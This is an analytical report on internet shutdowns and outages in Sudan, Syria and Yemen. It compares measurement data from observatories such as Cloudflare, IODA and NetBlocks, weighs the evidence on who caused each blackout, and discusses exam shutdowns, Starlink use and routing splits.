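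A Reuters report of 5 February, republished by The New Arab as *Sudanese RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan*, cited sources who said the RSF had forced Zain to stop service in Port Sudan and River Nile state, both held by the army. If they were right, Zain's customers in Port Sudan, where the government was based, lost service days before the company's national traffic collapsed. Zain's apology would then have been for this regional cut, which Cloudflare's summary does not record separately.

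A later Reuters report, reprinted in The New Daily as *Sudan left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*, cited four industry sources who said that the RSF began shutting down the networks on 5 February and finished two days later. The end date agrees with the measurements of Zain, but the start date is three days late. An earlier Reuters report had cited NetBlocks data in which MTN and Sudani fell to zero or close to it from Friday 2 February. The measurements are better evidence of when traffic stopped. The sources may have been thinking of the moves against Zain, or of the day the story broke.

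### Six days, ten days or 107

Published accounts of the blackout's length differ by a factor of nearly 18. The New Arab's *Sudan's communication blackout ends as Sudani network restored* (2024) gives six days, counting from the loss of the last provider to Sudani's announcement on 12 February that service was gradually returning. Access Now's *The Sudan conflict* (2024) gives nearly ten days. The Internet Society's entry gives 107 days and 9 hours, from the afternoon of 2 February to the night of 19 May.

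All three can be defended, because the networks came back one at a time. Cloudflare saw traffic begin to return at Sudatel on 11 February and at Zain on 3 March. MTN's traffic had not returned by the end of March, and the company announced that it was back on 24 May. The outage lasted about a week if measured to the first sign of recovery, and more than three months if measured to the return of the last network.

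Even a recovery in national traffic could be misleading, because service did not return to the same places. Sudani and Zain resumed service by building new data centres in Port Sudan. People reported that Sudani was working again in Port Sudan, Kassala and Atbara, all in the east and north-east, while an Access Now campaigner told The New Arab that traffic was still very low. *Internet Lifeline Sudan*, from the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, described the east as partly reconnected while Khartoum and large parts of the country remained isolated.

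Clingendael also says that the shutdown cut off almost 30 million people. Khalil (2025), a study of Sudan's telecoms for the digital-rights group SMEX, gives both that figure and one of more than 14 million. The larger figure includes people who could no longer make phone calls, and the smaller is close to the number of internet users in Sudan. None of the observatories measures voice calls, so their data left out most of the harm.

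### Who switched the networks off

The measurements show which networks failed, in what order, how completely, and when each came back. Two competitors went offline together, so unrelated faults are very unlikely, but a shared fault is still possible on that evidence alone. Khalil notes that Sudatel owns most of the national backbone, so a failure there might have taken MTN down too. Cloudflare said only that the seizure of data centres was the likely cause. Evidence of who gave an order, and why, has to come from witnesses.

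On 4 February the group Digital Rights Lab – Sudan posted that its sources had confirmed that the RSF had taken over internet providers' data centres in Khartoum. Industry sources told Reuters that RSF soldiers had threatened engineers with a blackout unless they restored service to Darfur, the largely RSF-controlled western region, which had been offline for months. The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, describes an expired ultimatum to Zain over Darfur and similar threats to the other two companies. A telecoms officer later told Khalil that the RSF had gone to the headquarters of all three companies and forced them to shut down. Access Now also said that the RSF sabotaged Zain equipment and threatened to destroy more.

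The RSF made no official comment to Reuters. An RSF source said the group had nothing to do with the outages and accused the army of ordering the ones in Darfur, which had drawn much less concern abroad. A telecoms official instead blamed the Darfur outages on a lack of fuel and conditions too dangerous for repair crews. On 12 February The New Arab still described responsibility for the national blackout as unclear.

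The sources blaming the RSF are not ideal. The state news agency supports the army. The industry sources are anonymous, and several of the reports may rely on the same few people. The companies publicly cited only the conflict and circumstances beyond their control.

But their account fits details that a technical fault would not easily explain. If Zain's service did fail first in army-held areas, someone was choosing where it failed. Reuters' sources said the RSF had shut down the first two networks without permanent damage, yet the companies had to build new sites in army territory to restore service, as one would expect if they could not get back into their own buildings. A researcher also told Khalil that the RSF had posted on Twitter about being inside Sudatel's data centre. The case is strong, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from people's accounts.

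### Darfur, where the line was already flat

The observatories published almost nothing about the blackout in Darfur that supposedly provoked the national one. Cloudflare's summary for the quarter covers the three companies in detail but does not mention Darfur.

Zalingei, the capital of Central Darfur, lost all telecommunications in May 2023 and was still cut off in late October, according to Freedom House, which relies here on Sudanese news outlets. In July, local reports blamed an RSF order that barred maintenance workers from refuelling the generators. Freedom House cites IODA for only one wartime event, a dip on 17 August 2023, when only about 27% of Sudanese networks answered its tests for roughly four hours. Zalingei was then in its fourth month without service, and it remained cut off after the dip ended that day. A power failure that affected five states for five days that August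 is much more likely to have caused the dip than anything in Darfur.

IODA's alert rule could hardly have detected the blackout in Zalingei even with better data, because its baseline is a seven-day median. After a town has been offline for half a week, the median reflects the outage and the rule no longer registers a drop. Cloudflare's week-on-week charts have the same weakness from the eighth day. A five-month blackout can trigger these tests only when it begins, and only if the town is large enough to affect the total. IODA does publish figures for provinces, but a geolocation database may well record a mobile user in Zalingei as being where the operator's equipment is.

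The local reports have problems too. In *Three years of blackouts in western Sudan*, Madibu's February 2026 report for Radio Dabanga, a telecoms engineer dates the loss of coverage in Darfur, Kordofan and parts of Khartoum to July 2023. But Freedom House reports that service returned to the Darfur city of Nyala that September, and to El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, in November. So the region had separate blackouts with service in between, which people there may remember as one.

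Sources blame both sides for the cuts. The same engineer cites what he calls credible but unconfirmed information that the army ordered the cuts in RSF territory. Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) likewise says that Burhan had the networks shut down from the start of the war. One entry in Khalil's list of disruptions supports this. On 16 April 2023, the second day of fighting, the government's regulator ordered MTN to cut internet access, and service came back within hours. But a Zain employee told Madibu that the local RSF authorities caused the most recent loss of service in West Darfur, in late 2025. Zain's network had been running in El Geneina, and people had travelled there from other states to reactivate their banking apps. The employee said the company could restore service the same day if the RSF agreed.

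An expert whom Madibu interviewed says both sides would have a financial motive, because cutting off a district deprives the enemy of income. About 40% of telecoms revenue goes to the finance ministry in tax, and banking apps have become one of the safer ways to move money. Looting and theft have caused much of the remaining disruption. Copper cable, generators and solar panels have gone missing across Darfur, and other workers report that thieves took some of the equipment to Chad and the Central African Republic.

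### El Fasher

El Fasher, in North Darfur, was the army's last big stronghold in the region. The RSF besieged it for about 18 months, captured it in late October 2025, and then massacred civilians there. Middle East Eye's *Radio silence* (2025) reconstructs the last days from interviews with soldiers, commanders and telecoms workers. A source at an international telecoms company described severe disruption across Darfur and Kordofan from 24 to 26 October. Soldiers said their radios, walkie-talkies and satellite phones all stopped working at once on the afternoon of the 26th.

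The soldiers blamed jamming. People who had fled the city said that two unfamiliar drones had been circling one neighbourhood for five hours a day, and that nobody could connect to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, while they were in the air. Sudan Tribune's *Darfur governor blames foreign intelligence for El Fasher's fall* (2025) reports that the governor went further and blamed foreign intelligence agencies. A technologist at Human Rights Watch told Middle East Eye that jamming so many frequencies at once would be pretty complex. One of the outlet's sources also said that commanders had used Starlink to get their withdrawal approved, so the service had not failed completely. Those blaming jamming had a motive, because others were accusing them of abandoning the city.

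The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) says that El Fasher's thin link to the outside world ran through Starlink connections managed by the RSF, and that communications were cut before the final advance. If so, jamming would have been less necessary, because whoever manages a terminal can switch it off. After the capture, according to the news site Darfur24, the RSF confiscated all the Starlink equipment in the city, leaving it with no phone or internet service.

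National figures would not settle any of this. About 260,000 people were trapped in the city. Even if all of them had been online, they would have made up less than 2% of Sudan's roughly 14 million internet users, well within the ordinary variation of a national traffic chart. For months they had been able to reach the outside world only through Starlink, so Sudanese networks had little of their traffic left to lose.

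The episode also seems to be missing from Access Now's human-compiled count. The *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, none of them in Sudan. They include cases in Syria, Yemen and Myanmar where the authorities confiscated dishes.

### Ten cuts for school exams

Between 13 and 23 April 2026, the Sudanese government cut the internet ten times to stop pupils cheating in the national school-leaving exams. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports from Cloudflare's data that each cut lasted about three and a half hours, from 13:45 to 17:15 local time, or about 35 hours in total. MTN had announced on Facebook that it would suspend service during those hours on exam days, on government orders, which leaves little doubt about the cause.

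The measured times of the exam shutdowns match a published schedule, and an operator has named the party responsible. Researchers had neither kind of evidence in February 2024. Sources differ only on the number of exam shutdowns. Ohlsen counts ten, and the Internet Society's tracker has a separate entry for the second day, *Sudanese Internet connectivity curtailed during examination period*. Under Access Now's rules, a whole exam period counts as one shutdown.

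*It's Exam Season in Sudan, and That Means Internet Shutdowns* (Mitchell, 2026) breaks down Cloudflare's traffic for 13 April by network. Traffic dropped on every local provider but not on Starlink. A Starlink dish sends its traffic to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station that can be in another country. The traffic bypasses MTN's equipment and the gateways of Sudatel and Zain, so an order to Sudanese companies has no effect on it.

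### How much of Sudan is on Starlink?

Starlink reached Darfur in late 2023 and spread because nothing else worked. Shopkeepers put dishes on their roofs and sold access to people who queued with their phones, often for more than 3,000 Sudanese pounds an hour. In January 2024 the regulator asked the interior ministry to keep the devices out of the country, but a month later the army was giving some to the Khartoum state government to restore service around Omdurman. Starlink said that at the end of April 2024 it would block terminals in countries where it had no licence, including Sudan, but dishes in Darfur were still working in May. Traders in Darfur told Madibu that satellite connections had kept their business with Chad and South Sudan running almost normally. The RSF also used Starlink, and Africa Intelligence says the group used it to run its operations.

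According to Mitchell, Starlink had 27% of the Sudanese market by March 2026, up from 0% in April 2025. That made it the country's second-largest provider, although it had no licence to operate there. Out of 14 million internet users, 27% would be nearly 3.8 million people.

Both figures in that comparison are doubtful. The 0% cannot describe use in Sudan, since Reuters had reported more than a year earlier that the terminals were proliferating. Smugglers brought many of them in from neighbouring countries, and the terminals worked by roaming, so their users may have been counted elsewhere. Part of the jump is therefore probably people who were already connected and were only later counted in Sudan.

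The 27% is more likely too high than too low. Market shares of this kind appear to rest on APNIC's advertising counts, and APNIC has warned that these inflate Starlink's figures, as they did for Yemen. The total number of users is also uncertain, because the latest official estimate of how many Sudanese are online dates from 2022, before the war.

Starlink's share can also grow without any new dishes if the local networks lose customers. Middle East Eye reported in 2025 that the three mobile companies could reach only 30% of their former customers. Suppose that before this loss, Starlink's users saw 100 of every 1,000 advertisements shown in Sudan and customers of the local networks saw the other 900. If the 900 fell to 270, Starlink's unchanged 100 would be 27% of the total. Most of the local networks' losses came before April 2025, so they do not explain the rise in Starlink's share over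 the following year. They do mean that 27% is a share of a much smaller online population than Sudan had in peacetime.

Starlink is clearly important in Sudan, whatever the exact figure. Its traffic continued when the local networks stopped, and residents of Darfur told Madibu that it had reached villages that had never had coverage. The exam shutdowns offer a way to check the estimate without relying on advertising data, because most of the traffic Cloudflare still receives from Sudan while the local providers are off must be Starlink's. If about a quarter of the normal volume remained during those hours, the estimate would look reasonable, given that people who pay by the hour or share a dish may use less data than others, but if only a few per cent remained, it would be hard to defend. Neither Mitchell nor Ohlsen gives a figure for how much remained.

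## Syria: the same silence from different causes

Syria's whole internet connection has gone down at different times because of government orders, sabotage and, by one engineer's account, a power loss on a single link. Nearly all the country's traffic runs through one state company, Syrian Telecom, so any of these can remove Syria from the world's routing tables. A first-hand explanation of the most famous outage, in 2012, did not come out until 13 years later.

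### The outage of November 2012

Syria went offline at 12:26 pm Damascus time on 29 November 2012, in the second year of its civil war. Cowie (2012), in *Syrian Internet Is Off The Air*, reported that all 84 of the country's address blocks had become unreachable. Five blocks of Syrian-registered addresses, announced by the Indian carrier Tata Communications, stayed up for another 12 hours. Cowie suspected that the servers behind them were abroad, out of reach of whatever had cut off the rest. The OSINT Journal (2012), a blog that copied later updates from Cowie's firm, Renesys, records that test packets to those five blocks then got no further than Tata's network in New Jersey.

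Cloudflare's *How Syria Turned Off the Internet* (Prince, 2012) reports that routes through the carrier PCCW disappeared first and routing shifted mainly to Turk Telekom. Two minutes later Turk Telekom's routes were gone too, and Cloudflare received no more requests from Syria. *Syria disappears from the Internet* (King and Dainotti, 2012) shows the same break in data from CAIDA's network telescope, which picked up six packets from Syrian addresses during the entire blackout. Three unrelated measurements agreed on when the country went down and how completely. Cloudflare's *Syrian Internet access reestablished starting 1432 UTC* (2012) dates the first reconnection to 1 December, 52 hours after the blackout began.

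The information minister denied that the state had cut the internet. He said "terrorists", the government's word for the rebels, had attacked lines and disconnected some regions. FDD's *Syria’s Internet Shutdown Leaves Information Void, May Signal Escalating War* (2012) reports that another official blamed technical problems, and cites analysts who thought an order from President Bashar al-Assad far more likely.

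Prince made the most specific case that the shutdown was ordered. The outage covered the whole country, which contradicted the minister. Syria had four international cables, three landing at Tartous on the coast and one running overland through Turkey. To cause the outage by cutting cables, someone would have had to cut all four at once. The routes also disappeared in an orderly way, which looked to Cloudflare's engineers like a change in router settings, though Prince added that they could not know for sure.

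A dead link can also produce orderly withdrawals, which weakens the argument from them. Neighbouring routers regularly send each other short messages to confirm that the connection is alive. If the link fails and these messages stop arriving, the router abroad waits for a set time (commonly 90 or 180 seconds), then deletes the Syrian routes and sends out the withdrawals itself. An archive several networks away records withdrawals whether Syria's routers withdrew the routes or the link failed, and a two-minute spread between carriers fits both. The logs of the routers next to Syria's would have shown which happened, and in *Syria off the net*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Frank (2012) wished that the routers' owners would share them. One of Cloudflare's engineers conceded in an Ars Technica interview, copied by The Gipster (2012), that they were "a few hops removed" and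 could tell only that the routes had gone.

If the government ordered the outage, it is also unclear why it would have cut itself off. CERT.at (2014), Austria's computer emergency response team, noted in its log that even a range of addresses attributed to the Syrian government went offline, and called this strange. By contrast, in the first shutdown the government ordered, one morning in June 2011, 40 of the country's 59 networks disappeared over half an hour, but those of the government and important industries stayed online (Madory, 2025, *Keeping Syria connected during war*).

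Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, gave another explanation in an interview Wired published in August 2014. *Snowden Says the NSA Shut Down Syria's Internet* (Volz, 2014) summarises his claim that hackers at the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to break into a core router at a large Syrian provider to read the country's emails, and brought the network down by mistake. The claim is hearsay, because Snowden was repeating what an intelligence officer had told him in the spring of 2013.

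A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014) linked Snowden's account to two 15-minute drops in traffic that Cloudflare had recorded on 25 and 27 November, suggesting that the NSA might have been preparing the router on those days. Renesys had earlier considered whether one short outage was a practice run for a shutdown, but admitted this was a stretch. A failing power supply would explain such drops just as well.

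Doug Madory, who had analysed the outage for Renesys, later got to know a senior Syrian Telecom engineer whom he calls Mahmoud. Mahmoud, who recalled dealing with the outage, said all the international circuits ended in one building on Al Thawra Street in Damascus. By November 2012, he said, the company had lost its backup links and depended entirely on a 400-kilometre fibre route from Damascus through Homs to Tartous. On 29 November one of the links along that route lost power.

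This account is one man's recollection, published under a pseudonym, but several details support it. Renesys wrote at the time that the land paths to Turkey had been unreliable for months, and Cowie noted that Syria had lost Deutsche Telekom as a carrier earlier in November. A power failure would also have taken down the government's own addresses. Turk Telekom was the main remaining carrier for two minutes, but that does not contradict the account, because a routing table lists the companies that carry traffic, not the cables they use.

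In January 2025 saboteurs cut the fibre between Damascus and Homs, and all of Syria lost access for several hours, according to Madory's *Syrian Subsea Cable Link Downed in Latest Act of Telecom Sabotage*. This refutes the argument about four cables, since one inland break was enough. A power failure is the best-supported explanation for the 2012 outage, although Madory's article doesn't explain why service took two days to return. The public measurements cannot rule out a disabled router or a shutdown order.

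After another nationwide outage in May 2013, Cloudflare again argued that withdrawals across all carriers do not look like a cable cut. This time it had better evidence, because three address blocks, totaling about 45,000 addresses, had stayed reachable through Deutsche Telekom. That suggests somebody chose what to keep online, unless those blocks had a separate physical link.

### Exam shutdowns

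The cause of Syria's exam shutdowns is hardly in doubt. In June 2016, officials from two ministries and military intelligence told Syrian Telecom to disconnect the country on exam mornings, because people had been intercepting the papers on their way to schools and posting them online. Mahmoud wrote the commands that stopped the company's border routers from announcing Syria's addresses to foreign carriers in the hours before each exam. Once the exam began, the routes came back and the company was to switch off mobile data instead. CircleID's *Syria Shuts Down Internet to Prevent Cheating During National High School Exams* (2016) reported nine such outages in a second round of exams by 11 August, each from about 4 to 8 am.

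On 13 June 2016 the internet shutdown started an hour and a half late. Routing archives show the delay but not the reason for it. An intelligence officer had failed to make the usual phone call the night before, and staff had instructions not to act without it. The telecommunications minister eventually called, furious, and ordered the shutdown himself. Military intelligence then detained the networking manager and interrogated him for hours about why he had obeyed the minister.

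Mahmoud's method leaves an unusual trace because, without announced routes, packets can leave Syria but replies cannot get back in. A browser has to exchange messages with a website before it can request a page, so web requests fall to zero. A phone looking up a site's address in the domain name system usually just sends a query, and sends another if no answer comes. Cloudflare's *Exam-ining recent Internet shutdowns in Syria, Iraq, and Algeria* (2024) found that during the 2024 shutdowns announced addresses fell to zero or nearly so and web traffic stopped, while queries to Cloudflare's domain-name service rose sharply. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* describes the same rise during an earlier round of exams, when test messages sent to trace paths into the country also failed completely. This kind of shutdown is visible in routing, probing and web traffic data, unlike the one in Iran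 in 2026, where the routes stayed in place.

Syrian Telecom also published the timetable. In one notice for 2024, quoted by Internet Society (2024), it announced that the internet would be off from 6 to 11 am and phone service from 8 to 9:30. SMEX reports that the education minister promised in 2021 to end the shutdowns from the next school year, but that the company published another schedule in August 2022.

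The government that replaced Assad's changed how exam shutdowns worked in 2025, announcing that it would cut only mobile service, and only near exam centres while pupils were in the exam halls. *Shutdown season* (Belson, 2025) lists cuts from 8:15 to 9:00 am on 21, 24 and 29 June, and *Online outages* (Cloudflare, 2025) lists six more between 12 July and 3 August. The Internet Society (2025) recorded a considerable fall in national traffic, even though landlines were exempt.

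Announced address space fell only partly this time. Even a partial fall is surprising, because switching off the towers around a school doesn't change the routing table. It suggests that operators took whole mobile networks offline, over a wider area than promised in the statement. Active probing is probably the least useful way to measure this kind of shutdown, since pings seldom reach phones.

On 10 June 2025, 11 days before the first of these cuts, landline broadband failed in several provinces. Traffic dropped by as much as two thirds for two hours, networks stopped announcing some addresses, and domain-name queries rose, as they do on exam mornings. Belson found no other sign that the outage was ordered, and nobody explained it. A rise in queries shows only that replies are not getting back, which a faulty router can cause as easily as a deliberate shutdown.

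In 2026 the communications ministry announced that it would stop cutting the internet for exams. The Syrian Future Movement's *The start of the 2026 high school exams* (2026), a statement by a political group, welcomed the decision. Ohlsen's review of that spring for Cloudflare lists exam shutdowns in Iraq and Sudan but none in Syria.

### Inferring an order from the pattern

Most shutdowns come without a timetable, so researchers have looked for other signs of intent. The figures below show the differences in timing that Bischof and colleagues found in IODA's records for January 2018 to August 2021.

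| | Shutdowns | Other outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Duration is a multiple of 30 minutes | over 55% | 15% |
| Starts on the hour or half hour | 87.4% | 39.6% |
| Median interval between events in the same country | 1 day | 39 days |
| Interval of exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 days | 67.7% | 0.17% |
| Visible drop in all three IODA signals | 94.5% | 55.3% |

Dividing the first column by the second shows roughly how strongly each clue suggests a shutdown. A start on the hour or half hour is only about 2.2 times as common among shutdowns. An interval of exactly one, two, three or four days is about 400 times as common, but it can be measured only after a second cut.

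The political calendar also helps distinguish shutdowns from other outages. On election days, countries had a 1.6% chance of a shutdown and a 0.3% chance of another kind of national outage. On other days, the chances were 0.1% and 0.2%. An outage on an election day was therefore a shutdown about 84% of the time (1.6 / 1.9), compared with a third of the time on other days. Shutdowns were even more common on coup days, at 28.6%, but that is only two of the seven coups in the dataset.

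Three governments account for 79% of the 182 shutdowns behind these timing figures, with 53 in Myanmar, 52 in Syria and 38 in Iraq. The regular intervals largely reflect exam timetables and Myanmar's nightly cuts.

The labels are also imperfect. Bischof and colleagues counted an outage as a shutdown if it fell within an event on Access Now's list, or if their own notes recorded a government order or an exam. They counted all other outages as non-shutdowns, including any shutdowns that nobody had exposed. An accidental fault during a listed exam season would count as a shutdown. In Syria, 43 separate outages matched only five Access Now entries.

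The clues conflict for the November 2012 outage. It began at 12:26 pm and did not recur the next day, as one would expect of an accident. But it was visible in routes, unsolicited traffic and web requests, which is more typical of a shutdown. The June 2011 cut, which the government did order, began at 6:35 am.

Bischof and colleagues suggested that investigators check whether the country is an autocracy, whether there was an election, coup or protest that day, whether the outage began on the hour, and whether all three IODA signals dropped together. In wartime Syria under Assad, the answer to the first two questions was nearly always yes. *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages* describes plans to build a "Shutdown Indicator" into IODA based on these findings.

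Ohlsen compared two outages in Tanzania, a deliberate shutdown around the election of October 2025 and a power failure on 27 June 2026, and found that they left "nearly identical" telemetry in Cloudflare's data. This is compatible with the findings of Bischof and colleagues, because Ohlsen was comparing the loss of traffic, while they were mostly comparing times and dates. The timing of the October 2025 outage, around an election, would have suggested that it was ordered. Duration would have been a poor guide, since the power failure depressed traffic for at least five hours, close to the median for a shutdown. Analysts could tell the two apart because they had information from outside the traffic data, but in Syria in 2012 the only official information came from a government at war.

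### The fall of Assad and the sabotage since

The offensive that overthrew Assad began on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo on 30 November and reached Damascus on 8 December. Meng and Kelly report in *Syria faces Internet Outages as Assad regime falls* that the number of networks answering IODA's pings dropped drastically on 4 December, the day before the rebels captured Hama. The number partly recovered on 11 December but was still below its old level in mid-January. The telescope count for Syrian Telecom also fell, and Cloudflare's data confirmed the loss.

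In wartime, the IODA team interprets such drops as the result of destroyed equipment, power failures, or people switching off their equipment when they flee. Meng and Kelly do not estimate how much each contributed. Repairs or restored electricity are a more plausible explanation for the partial recovery than families returning home within three days of the fall of Damascus. The lasting shortfall could be due to either damage or people leaving. The measurements are also poor evidence of what people with phones experienced that week.

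Saboteurs have caused several outages since then. After the January 2025 cut, another in March took the whole country offline again. On 14 June 2026 someone severed Syria's connection to Aletar, a submarine cable to Alexandria, and traffic to the country fell by 22%. A count of visible address blocks would have missed the disruption because Syria's routes all stayed online, with some moving to carriers in Cyprus, Jordan and Italy.

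The first reports described a break at sea, but Syrian Telecom's photographs showed a fibre that someone had sawn through in a manhole. The company restored service in 50 hours, which also suggested a fault on land, because a repair at sea requires a ship and can take weeks. The duration would have been misleading about the cause, however, because planned shutdowns tend to last a multiple of 30 minutes, as this outage did.

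Syrian Telecom blamed a "systematic sabotage campaign". Madory finds this unsurprising, since Assad loyalists have been attacking infrastructure and are strongest on the coast, where the cables land. The government has also licensed small wireless providers to fill gaps in coverage, and Madory mentions a concern that this could in future give people a commercial motive to damage the cheaper state service where the two compete.

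### Northern Syria through Turkey

In the summer of 2013 Madory noticed that Aleppo, then Syria's largest city, seemed to go offline whenever Syrian Telecom lost its connection to Turk Telekom. The outages did not show up in route withdrawals or ping replies. The presence of the Turkish link in public routing data was a better indicator of whether the north was online.

The reason for the long outage that August became known only through Mahmoud. The Islamic State group had captured him on a bus, and under interrogation he told his captors about a telecoms site in the town of Saraqib. Fighters then pulled the fibre-optic cards out of the site's routers.

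Engineers reconnected Aleppo on 8 October 2013 with a fibre line through Idlib to Turkey. They borrowed an unused AS number, AS24814, from the Syrian Computer Society because Syrian Telecom's own numbers would not have worked. To prevent loops, a router rejects any route that already lists its own network, so the routers in Damascus would have discarded routes to Aleppo that arrived from abroad under those numbers. While AS24814 was in use, anyone with access to routing data could follow the north separately from the rest of Syria. The line lasted until March 2015, when rebels blew up the equipment in Idlib after the government refused to pay a ransom for it. Aleppo got service back that November through a microwave link to the coast. AS24814 disappeared for good when fibre replaced that link in October 2016.

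A US government contact urged Madory to publish his first article on Aleppo as soon as possible. It appeared on 30 August 2013, and The Washington Post, which had its own tip from someone in the US government, ran the story within hours. The next day President Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorise military action in Syria. The measurements were accurate, but Madory came to suspect that officials had used them to produce bad headlines about Assad at a convenient moment.

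Idlib, the last stronghold of Assad's opponents, later built its own network, which reached the internet through Turkey. National figures for Syria appear to have left it out. On exam mornings in 2024, Syrian traffic on Cloudflare's charts fell to zero, and Cloudflare found only two networks announcing addresses from the country, both belonging to Syrian Telecom. Withdrawing routes in Damascus could not have disconnected Idlib's providers, so some traffic should have remained if the charts had included them. Cloudflare probably counted their users as Turkish.

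Engineers are now trying to merge the two networks. The work is technically difficult, and it is harder because many people on each side still distrust the other. If Idlib's users move to Syrian Telecom addresses, Syria's measured traffic will rise even if nobody new gets online.

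## Yemen: two rival networks and a satellite provider in the wrong place

Yemen entered its civil war with one main internet provider, YemenNet, owned by the state's Public Telecommunication Corporation. The Houthis, a northern movement that Iran supports, gained control of YemenNet when they seized the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014. The internationally recognised government, which Saudi Arabia supports, fled to the southern port of Aden and for several years depended on the Houthi-controlled provider for internet access.

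The Houthis made use of this. Recorded Future's *Underlying Dimensions of Yemen’s Civil War*, a 2018 study by a US security company, says they had cut off Aden and cites reports that they severed more than 80% of YemenNet's fibre lines. On the night of 7 December 2017, the Houthi-run communications ministry switched off the whole country's internet for about half an hour. Routing data published by SMEX clearly show the outage.

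### Two networks in one country

In June 2018 the government launched its own provider, AdenNet, with money from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), routers from the Chinese company Huawei and a single foreign connection through Saudi Telecom. According to CircleID (2018), Madory, then at Oracle, spotted AdenNet in the global routing table and reported that Yemen's internet was splitting along the front lines. In Ukraine, by contrast, existing networks changed their routes. *Impact of the First Months of War on Routing and Latency* (Luconi and Vecchio, 2022) summarises studies which found that traffic from occupied Crimea moved to Russian carriers and that networks in the Donbas gradually shifted the same way.

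YemenNet's main AS number is AS30873 and AdenNet's is AS204317, so anyone with routing data can follow the two sides separately. AdenNet is the smaller network. The *ASN Lookup Tool*, a public directory of networks, lists four address blocks and two foreign providers for AdenNet, and 115 IPv4 routes and four providers for YemenNet. Many of YemenNet's routes cover large blocks, and Cloudflare put the network's usual total in August 2025 at 870 /24 blocks.

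| | YemenNet | AdenNet |
|---|---|---|
| Under the control of | Houthi authorities, Sanaa | Recognised government, Aden |
| IPv4 space, in /24 blocks | about 870 | 4 |
| Foreign providers | Zain Omantel, Global Cloud Xchange, Arelion, Cogent | Saudi Telecom, Djibouti Telecom |

AdenNet's four blocks make up about 0.5% of the combined total. IODA's national routing alert requires a fall of more than 1%, so the government's entire network could disappear without triggering it. IODA also plots individual networks, where the loss would be obvious. Checking whether AdenNet's website loads would prove little, because in 2018 the site ran on a US hosting company's server.

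YemenNet's longer list of carriers doesn't necessarily make it the safer of the two networks because, as in Syria, several carriers can depend on one cable. In January 2020, damage to one submarine cable, FALCON, cut Yemen's capacity by 80%, according to CircleID (2020). Another cable, AAE-1, lands at Aden, but Yemen Policy Center (2022), in an interview with the digital-rights advocate Fahmi al-Baheth, describes it as unused because of a dispute between rival versions of TeleYemen, which handles Yemen's international links. All of YemenNet's carriers in 2018 were partners in AAE-1, according to Recorded Future, but that doesn't show that YemenNet could use the cable as a second route out of the country. The land links to Saudi Arabia and Oman were also cut.

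Customers are also less neatly divided than the routing table suggests. Alhurra's *Starlink and Yemen’s Digital Sovereignty* lists Yemen Mobile, Sabafon and YOU among the operators under Houthi control, and says that the Houthis can cut service to government-held areas at will. They reportedly did so in August 2026, while attacking army camps in the east. A journalist quoted in NewsYemen's Arabic article *The al-Abr attack is a reminder of the government's failure on telecoms* said that they disconnected the district of al-Abr from Yemen Mobile and other services. NewsYemen is hostile to the Houthis. Measurements from abroad could hardly show whether the cutoff happened, because al-Abr is a thinly populated desert district and its phones use addresses that belong to operators based in Sanaa.

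The Houthis don't cause every network failure in the south. Almontasaf Net's *Continuous outages of AdenNet and Yemen Mobile in al-Tawahi* (2026), another partisan article in Arabic, complains that people in much of Aden cannot make calls, even for an ambulance, and calls the city hostage to a network that its enemy runs. Houthi control could explain the failures at Yemen Mobile, but AdenNet belongs to the government.

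### The air strike of January 2022

At about 10:15 pm on 20 January 2022, an air strike by the Saudi- and UAE-led coalition destroyed a Public Telecommunication Corporation building in Hodeidah, the Red Sea port where the FALCON cable comes ashore. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), the strike killed five people who had gathered outside for a football match, three of them children. By about 1 am, nearly all of Yemen was offline.

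Tomé (2022) reported in *Internet outage in Yemen amid airstrikes* that traffic to Cloudflare fell almost to zero within half an hour. A burst of routing messages at about 12:55 am signalled that YemenNet's addresses were no longer reachable. NetBlocks (2022) recorded the same collapse in its scans of Yemeni addresses, and Google's traffic fell too, so the outage was visible in every kind of measurement.

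AdenNet's customers stayed online, as Access Now's *Internet shutdowns in Yemen* (2022) noted. So did aid workers with satellite dishes. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a UN-led group that provides communications in emergencies, reported in *ETC Situation Report #64* (2022) that all 16 of its satellite sites kept working and that most UN agencies had their own dishes.

The published times disagree, and some of the disagreement comes from time zones. Yemen is three hours ahead of UTC.

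| Source | Start, local time | End, local time |
|---|---|---|
| Google traffic | 21 January, about 00:30 | 25 January, about 00:30 |
| Cloudflare traffic | 21 January, 00:30 to 01:00 | not given |
| IODA, as Human Rights Watch cites it | 21 January, 01:00 | early on 25 January |
| NetBlocks | 21 January, about 01:00 | early on 25 January |
| Emergency Telecommunications Cluster | early on 22 January | 25 January, 01:00 |
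| Access Now | 21 January | 24 January, about 01:00 |

Four days is the best-supported duration. The UN group's start date is a day late, since the measurements all show the collapse on 21 January. Access Now's end date looks a day early. When it was 1 am on 25 January in Yemen, it was still 10 pm on 24 January in UTC, so somebody may have combined the local hour with the UTC date. Access Now also says the outage lasted three and a half days, which doesn't fit its own dates. The Internet Society gives three days and two hours.

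The Internet Society's entry contains a more serious error. It gives the time when routes began to disappear from IODA's data as 21:30 local time, which would be 45 minutes before the bomb fell. The time must be in UTC, which makes it 00:30 in Yemen. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that the air strike could not have caused the outage.

The IODA readings are hard to check because they fall within a gap in its records left by its move between universities. PBS reported at the time that CAIDA, IODA's former home, had noted the outage, so the readings probably came from CAIDA's old system.

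None of these measurements could show that a bomb was responsible. During the outage, NetBlocks said it did not know whether anyone had deliberately targeted telecoms equipment. The evidence for the strike came from people on the ground and from images. Researchers from Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group, visited the site the next morning. Human Rights Watch verified nine photographs and five videos, the earliest a picture of smoke near the building, posted at 10:48 pm. A satellite image from 23 January shows several points of impact on the compound. The two groups found no sign of a military target there, and the coalition did not reply to their questions.

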